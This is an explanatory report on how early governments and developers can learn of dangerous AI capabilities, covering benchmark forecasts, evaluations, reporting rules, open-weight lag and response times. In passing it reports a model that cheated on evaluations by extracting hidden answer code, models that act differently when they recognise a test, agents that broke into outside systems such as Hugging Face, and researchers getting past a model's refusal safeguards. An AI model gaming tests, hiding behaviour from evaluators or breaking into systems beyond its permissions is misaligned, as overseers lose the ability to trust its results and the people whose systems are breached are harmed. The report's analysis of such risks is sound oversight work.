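Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of maths problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13 per cent that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

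A forecaster in March could have drawn a straight line through the July and March scores and predicted about 63 per cent for September. An S-shaped curve, which suits a score that starts near zero and cannot exceed 100, would have given about 79 per cent. So the trend alone was enough to predict a large gain, although it put near-perfect scores some months later than they arrived.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, expected a lower score than the curve implied. In an undated snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the median forecast for the end of 2026 was about 68 per cent, and traders gave a score of 90 or more only a 4 per cent chance.

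Part of the surprise probably came from errors in the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 48 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 had originally had wrong answers, even a perfect model could not have scored above about 60 per cent. Some of the corrections may have been minor, but GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38 per cent probably understated its ability. The final score corresponds to solving 40 of the remaining 41 problems.

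OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, so the scores might also have reflected leaked answers. Evidence from March suggests otherwise, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems that Epoch had held back and 25 per cent of those OpenAI could see. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance.

### How well have forecasters done?

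Forecasters have been better at predicting general progress than the Tier 4 result suggests, and worse at predicting some of the capabilities that governments would most want to know about. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict that year's results, and Epoch AI helped score the answers. Most respondents with experience in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually ready to predict fast progress.

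The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records on other questions. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

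Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third in the AI Digest survey, also underestimated progress. In January 2026 she expected a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

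| Question | Forecaster | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
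| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | At least 33% |
| 50 per cent time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra | 24 hours | About a working week by November |

On the four AI Digest benchmarks in the table, the median forecast was off by about ten points on average, with the largest error on cybersecurity. Some respondents had expected developers not to publish high Cybench scores, because the scores would attract scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many thought that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. Models could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving useful help to someone with basic training, which these respondents wrongly doubted they could do.

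The expert panel seems to have been following an old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected the 80 per cent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as in METR's first paper. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the forecast would have been about 7.5 hours.

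Forecasts of rare achievements are harder to score. In the panel's report (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20 per cent, according to Aigazine. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether 20 per cent was a good estimate.

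Some gains attract few forecasts. Most models now work through a hard problem by writing out a *chain of thought*, which people can read for signs of trouble. One group of researchers measures how long a task models can do without a chain of thought. The group had predicted that this time horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that *Astra*'s horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. That would be a capability jump in the strict sense, since it would have come years ahead of the trend. It would also affect how much overseers can learn by reading a model's reasoning.

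### Testing the model itself

Evaluators can test partly trained versions of a model during training and the finished model before release. These tests come late, but they use a real model and can check for a specific danger. Testing before release gives the public some notice, but the developer's own staff may already be using the model, so there can be no notice of harm that begins inside the company. METR's time-horizon evaluation alone usually takes at least one or two weeks, because staff have to set up access, adjust the software around the model and check for cheating.

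A test can show less than the model is able to do, a problem called *under-elicitation*. The model may need better tools, more time or another attempt. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on Tier 4, but eight different problems across the two. When Epoch AI pooled every run by every model it had tried in the GPT-5 period, it found that 57 per cent of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once, far more than any model could solve reliably. Such a pool is a kind of early warning, since later models may reliably solve problems that earlier ones solved only once. But Epoch estimated that the share solved would level off below 70 per cent no matter how many times the runs were repeated, so the pool gave no warning of gains on problems that no model had yet solved.

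Tests can also overstate a model's capability. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The way METR counted cheating could therefore determine whether the evaluation showed a jump in capability.

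METR treated none of the three as reliable. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That was sensible, but Lieutenant Tyler at Pearl Harbor also explained an unusual reading by what he already expected. This method works well unless the unusual reading comes from a real break in the trend.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it looks.

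### Setting the alert before the danger

Because tests are imperfect and take time, several developers have tried to set an alert some way below the capability that worries them. They set out these thresholds in their *safety frameworks*, published policies on how they will handle more dangerous models. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level below its "Critical" one, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached Critical for AI self-improvement. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework provide for *early-warning evaluations*, with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests.

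Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined the margin in terms of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Staff would test after every fourfold increase and set the alert at one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model falls just below the alert at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next, leaving it only a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

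If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the full sixfold margin lasts about nine months, but in the worst case only two months remain when the alert comes. If progress then doubles in speed, to a hundredfold a year, those two months shrink to one. A margin set in units of capability gives a developer less warning as progress speeds up, just as a fixed radar range gave the RAF less warning of faster bombers.

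Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as capabilities progressing, or Anthropic expecting them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation by AI must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the papers for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

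Cotra also shows why such an alert comes late. Progress depends on computing power and on better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed at present is ten times, because faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. A threshold based on staff reports of their own speed-up would have given an earlier alert, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

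The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends both below and above Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders cannot tell from the published report whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

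## Who is told of a new AI capability, and how long before it spreads?

A developer's own staff are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous, and they may use the model for weeks or months before the public hears of it. Government officials may hear next, if the developer tells them. Some months later, another developer releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and restricting the original can no longer contain the capability. Theft or misuse could cause harm earlier, but the release of the downloadable model is a reasonable marker for the end of a government's warning time.

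### Inside the company

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The British government's AI Security Institute ranks the model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

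OpenAI kept back for longer another model, which performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition in the summer of 2025. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the company launched GPT-5 that August but would not release the mathematics model for months. Two cases can't show what is typical, especially as outsiders know about both only because the companies announced them. Maheshwari and colleagues put the usual delay at "weeks or months".

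Another risk during this time, besides theft and misuse, is that a model will act against instructions while working on the company's own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) therefore recommends that developers test a model for *scheming* (hiding its real aims from its overseers) before staff start using it, rather than just before its release.

Some developers let outside evaluators test models before release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to compile the published figures on how long evaluators had, then spot-checked them. Many companies had disclosed that outsiders tested a model but not how long they had, so it is unclear whether they had enough time for an evaluation as slow as METR's.

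Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now all require developers to plan for and report on the risks of using their models internally. They want a new report whenever a substantially more capable model enters internal use. SB 53 by default requires a summary to the state's emergency services office only every three months. A company could start using a model the day after sending one summary and announce it six weeks later, before the next was due.

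### Notice to government

From 2023, an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report the results of dangerous-capability tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed a replacement, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. PPC Land (2026) describes its structure as closely mirroring that of Biden's order, except that developers take part voluntarily.

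According to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer can ask whether a model in progress counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. PPC Land and others describe this as 30 days before *public* release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave first to selected organisations that defend computer systems. If Pillsbury is right, officials could see such a model up to 30 days before those organisations do, and longer still before the public.

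The order sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum. Jen Easterly, who ran the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, writes in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (2026) that Trump scrapped an earlier version hours before he was due to sign it because he worried it would hinder companies. She adds that the new version shortened the review.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House statement quoted in an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They did not publish its text. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that they still would not discuss it. Outsiders therefore know the maximum notice agencies can get, but not how much they actually get or who reads the results. It is also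 unclear how voluntary the arrangement is, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models ten days after Trump signed the order.

The framework also has a large gap because it covers some closed models, which people can use only through the developer, but not *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has assessed some open-weight models after their release. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it came out, though well below those of the best closed American models. Defenders can learn from such tests what they face, but by then attackers can already download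 the model.

Britain's institute tests both kinds of model and publishes comparisons. The European Commission had to negotiate for access to Mythos Preview, and PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement on 1 June, at least a month after the April launch. Developers who sign the EU code agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time the model goes on the market, so the office is guaranteed notice but very little time to use it.

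### Reports after something goes wrong

Two American states also require reports of *critical safety incidents*. Since January 2026, California has required them within 15 days, and from January 2027, New York will require them within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of that threshold. The EU code's deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

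The twelve days between the two states' time limits could be decisive during a continuing attack on a power grid, but they matter less if the incident has revealed an ability that will take four months to spread. Both time limits also start only when the developer knows about the incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

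Both deadlines apply only to incidents, so unlike Chain Home they give no warning before the first attack. If a developer's test shows that a model can write a working cyberattack, but nobody has used it for one, neither deadline applies. The state might learn of the result from a summary of internal risks, but that could be months away.

### How long until anyone can download it

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight one and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The 2026 gap was eight points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

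The lag varies widely around the average. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index to calculate it in days for several major releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag is shortest on the day of a release and grows until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December the best one available was 93 days behind. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and counting from its first use inside the company would add weeks or months.

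Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. On the British institute's hacking tests, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks, but on the network attack it only got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute gives the network result less weight because it had few networks to test on and couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to sustain a long plan.

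Estimates of the lag can differ by months depending on the test. According to FutureSearch, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, more than seven on the network attack, and eight on CAISI's own tests.

None of those models had to match the jump of April 2026. The first serious attempt to do so came in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 scored the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would put it level with those of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

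These findings are compatible. Barry compared overall scores, whereas Fasano and colleagues asked whether the model could build a complete attack unaided. A model can gain that ability while still scoring lower overall, and the ability is what matters to a defender. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. Epoch has no such interest, and it found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

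Safeguards do little to extend the lag. Z.ai spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also trained the model to refuse malicious requests and added systems to screen them. Critics say such protections are harder to enforce once people can alter the model, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the protections 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

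The same lag can also mean a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models' time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. At METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long. Faster progress at the frontier thus makes closed models more useful to defenders during the lag, but it also makes the open models that arrive at the end of it more dangerous.

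### What distillation does to the lag

Rival developers can catch up faster by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because a team pays for the answer to a hard question once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

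People disagree about how much time distillation saves. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has reasons to prefer its own answer, and Reuters reported no estimate in months from either. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires advanced computing power.

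It also requires access to the stronger model's answers, so keeping a model inside the company or limiting it to trusted partners should lengthen the lag. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 still followed within five months. However, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-5.5, the other model behind the April jump, since April 23. Restricting one company's model gains little time if a competitor sells a similar one.

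### A clearing house for warnings

Even a prompt report is useless if it goes to an office that can't act on it. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a clearing house to deal with this, modelled partly on how security researchers report software flaws privately so that the maker can fix them before attackers find out.

Reports would come from *finders*, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers. A *coordinator*, which they suggested placing in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would judge how urgent each report was and pass it to a working group for that kind of danger. This is some of the work that the filter room did for Fighter Command. The groups would consist of *defenders*, agencies and companies able to act on the danger. If a test showed that a model could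 help design a nuclear weapon, for example, the report would go to a group led by the Department of Energy. Reports of a threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

Kraprayoon and colleagues budgeted $8 million a year for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, which at the upper end is more than one per person each week. They wanted the reports to cover capabilities rather than incidents. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), the longer study behind the proposal, also proposes using the system to share capabilities that could help defenders.

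The proposal relied on the reporting duties in Biden's order, and Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn them, as it did seven months later. Trump's 2026 order did provide for a clearing house, due by 2 July. According to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, it coordinates the use of AI to scan for software flaws, checks the findings and manages the distribution of patches to hospitals, banks and utilities. That is useful once a model has found a flaw, but it doesn't tell a health agency that a new model has become much better at biology.

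The United States therefore has government testers, a voluntary way to give some agencies access, and a clearing house for one consequence of one capability. It has no public system for routing reports of every kind of dangerous capability to the agencies responsible. In biology, according to War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established way to share such information. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a separate centre for routing reports of flaws in AI systems. In July 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS was still asking policymakers to increase the flow of information and enlarge CAISI.

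Developers could also give warning sooner. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, wants them to report *precursory* capabilities, lesser abilities that tend to come before a dangerous one, as soon as they find them. But rivals may not believe these reports. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses two competing laboratories, each with private evidence about a risk. Each may wait for too high a level of risk before acting because it fears losing its place in the race, so that even compelling evidence leads to no joint action. If a laboratory shares only its most alarming evidence, the other learns to discount it. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check it independently. A government tester could help by repeating the test for both laboratories.

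### A weekly council

Easterly proposed another remedy in August 2026, in a column the Oman Observer published as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She had worked in counterterrorism before leading the cybersecurity agency, and she compared the year's AI incidents to the scattered reports that reached American officials before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody had combined those reports into a picture that prompted action.

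She wants the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week, with technical leaders from the main American developers and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models, and discuss the most dangerous plausible explanation and what to do if it were true. A classified assessment would go to one White House official with the authority to order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

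Easterly thinks her council would need no new agency or law. As a precedent, she cites a group her agency ran in which competing technology companies shared information about cyber threats, though she admits it was hard and imperfect. Her council differs from the 2024 clearing house mainly because every assessment would have a named decision-maker, whereas the earlier proposal brought in the White House only for the gravest threats. The council would also consider weak signals together, so it might notice a pattern that no single report revealed. A weekly meeting could delay an urgent report by up to seven days, which is short compared with a lag of several months.

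The value of early notice to government depends on how soon after release a comparable open-weight model appears. Suppose officials get access to a model 30 days before release, and the open-weight model follows 120 days after release. Officials then have 150 days instead of 120, a quarter more. If the open-weight model follows after only 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the same 30 days increase their time by nearly half. The table marks which of the section's intervals come from dated events and which depend on someone's judgement that two models are equally capable.

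| Interval | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: internal use to announcement | At least 6 weeks | Measured, one case |
| US government access before release | Up to 30 days | Policy limit; actual use unknown |
| Mythos Preview: launch to confirmed EU access agreement | 1 to 2 months | Measured, one case |
| California: incident report | 15 days | Legal limit |
| New York: incident report, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Legal limit |
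| Weekly council: wait for the next meeting | Up to 7 days | Proposal |
| Closed to open-weight, general ability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | Estimate |
| Closed to open-weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 64 days | Dates measured, match estimated |
| Closed to open-weight, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 175 days | Dates measured, match estimated |
| Closed to open-weight, hacking, mid-2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Estimate |
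| Closed to open-weight, hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | Estimate |
| Mythos Preview to a downloadable model that builds complete attacks (Fasano and colleagues) | About 5 months | Dates measured, match estimated |

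## What can be done with a warning, and how long does each response take?

If an official learns of a dangerous AI capability four to seven months before anyone can download a model that has it, that may be plenty of time for some responses and far too little for others. A company can hold back a model the same day, but the European Union took more than four years to go from a draft law to binding rules for general-purpose models.

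### What developers can do

A developer that finds a dangerous capability before release can keep the model in-house or offer it only to selected customers. This is the fastest response because the developer needs nobody's permission. Restricting access protects against outsiders who would misuse the model, such as criminals looking for a hacking tool, and gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. It doesn't protect against thieves who copy the model, or against the model itself if it acts against instructions while the company's staff are using it.

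The time a delay gains also depends on competitors. If the nearest rival is two months from the same capability, a developer that waits six months postpones the capability's arrival by only two months. That is why restricting Claude Mythos Preview gained little time once OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5.

Safeguards let a company release a model and still block some of its uses. Anthropic (2026) describes its classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It built them mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Classifiers work only while the developer controls access to the model, since anyone with a copy can run it without them. Better security makes theft harder, but probably not for the most capable governments. Anthropic cites a report by the American research organisation RAND that calls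 the highest standard of protection "currently not possible".

Some dangers arise before release. A model might sabotage the training of its successors, for example, or AI might speed up research beyond what people can supervise. Withholding the model from the public does little to prevent these harms, so the developer would have to pause training or stop using the model internally. That is the most expensive response, because chips and staff stand idle while rivals catch up.

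### What governments can do

A government can act fastest with a power it already has. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. An order like that can stop a known model from a company within the government's reach, but it can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

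Governments can also make agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

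The accord contained no deadlines. Deadlines became public on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Companies that meet these deadlines will have hired auditors within 93 days of the signing and set minimum standards within 124. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

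These controls make somebody responsible for looking for problems, so they could help catch a model that breaks into outside systems during tests, as models from three of the six companies had done that year. They are less effective against a company that finds a problem and continues anyway.

The government task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early.

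Agreements between states are the slowest response, but they matter most when the danger comes from a race between countries or from a model that a company abroad can release. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two more years to draft a text. Most states wanted a binding agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Weapons are especially hard to agree on, so other agreements about AI might come sooner. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for such agreements and recommends a conditional treaty, in which states would settle in advance what should trigger stricter measures. That could shorten the response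 to a later warning, though states would still have to negotiate the treaty first.

Laws can bind companies that would ignore a voluntary agreement. Illinois passed one of the strictest American examples, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It covers AI that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not publish a safety framework or retain an independent auditor until 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits are annual, so the first published report could come even later.

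The EU's AI Act took much longer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the proposal to 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and their enforcement began a year later. In June 2026 the Council approved a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

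The same amendment also shows that legislators can move faster when a law already exists. On 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed to add a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December, less than seven months later.

### What everyone else can do

The harm a capability can do depends partly on how well prepared its targets are. Software companies can patch the flaws a model might find, and users can install the patches. A web browser may update itself within days, but a control unit in a power station may have no patch, and replacing it can take years. Attackers can also learn from a published fix, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed, so users have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

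Some procedural changes need no new technology. A bank that worries about cloned voices can tell staff to ring customers back before making large transfers. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment.

The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes adaptation from measures that change what AI systems can do or how they spread. It describes the two as complements and argues that adaptation deserves more attention. One large advantage of adaptation over controls on developers is that a patched flaw stays patched whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen copy.

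### Response times and warning times

The table gives the length of each response and the shortest kind of warning that would leave time for it.

| Response | Interval | Length | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai tests GLM-5.3 with security partners | Start of testing to release | 2 weeks | Weeks |
| White House Accord: auditors hired | Signing to deadline | 93 days | Months |
| US task force settles its approach | Charter to deadline | 120 days | Months |
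| White House Accord: minimum standards | Signing to deadline | 124 days | Months |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes, added to an existing law | Negotiators' deal to application | Just under 7 months | Months |
| Illinois SB 315: audits | Signature to start of duty | Almost 18 months | Years |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Proposal to application | 4 years 3 months | Years |
| EU AI Act: enforcement for those models | Proposal to start | 5 years 3 months | Years |
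| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Proposal to application | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | Years |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | First talks to decision to draft | 13 years | More than a decade |

Most of these figures understate the response time because they start after somebody had already drafted or agreed to something. The Illinois interval, for instance, leaves out the months of debate before the governor signed. The accord's figures are deadlines that the companies may miss. But legislators can choose a long interval to give companies time to prepare, so the slowest cases don't show how fast legislators could act if they were frightened.

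The gap between quick and slow responses is too large for better administration to close. With a few weeks' warning, a company can hold back a model and some users can patch their software. A few months may be enough for a voluntary agreement or a change to an existing law. A new law takes longer, so work on it has to start before anyone has tested, or even trained, the dangerous model.

A law that slow can't usefully target one model. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold (five doublings) between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audits. The law instead requires each developer to state which capabilities would pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do about them, and then to follow its own framework.

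### If-then commitments

In 1940 a group commander could send up a squadron with a single sentence because everyone had already agreed what to do when the order came. The nearest equivalent in AI is an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated measure if a model turns out to have a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, set out the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In a later paper (2024), he writes that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary.

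People who disagree about whether AI will soon be dangerous can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of them if the capability never arrives. It also lets them argue about what to do before a launch date is at stake.

Suppose a developer has 16 weeks between the first worrying test result and the harm. It needs three weeks to confirm the result, eight to decide on a response and 12 to build the safeguards. That makes 23 weeks, so it finishes seven weeks late. Committing to a response in advance might cut the decision to one week, and the developer would then finish exactly on time. If it had also half-built the safeguards in advance, it would finish with six weeks to spare. But even with both preparations, it would finish three weeks late if it took 12 weeks rather than three to confirm the result.

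By the time of Karnofsky's September statement, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had announced that they would have one by early 2025. The oldest, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU have drawn on them in writing their rules.

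The commitments have worked at least once. Anthropic turned on its third level of safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after it published the policy. It says it built better classifiers because of the policy than it otherwise would have, at a reasonable cost to the business. It acted before it was certain that its models had crossed the threshold, much as a controller might send up fighters to look at an unidentified aircraft.

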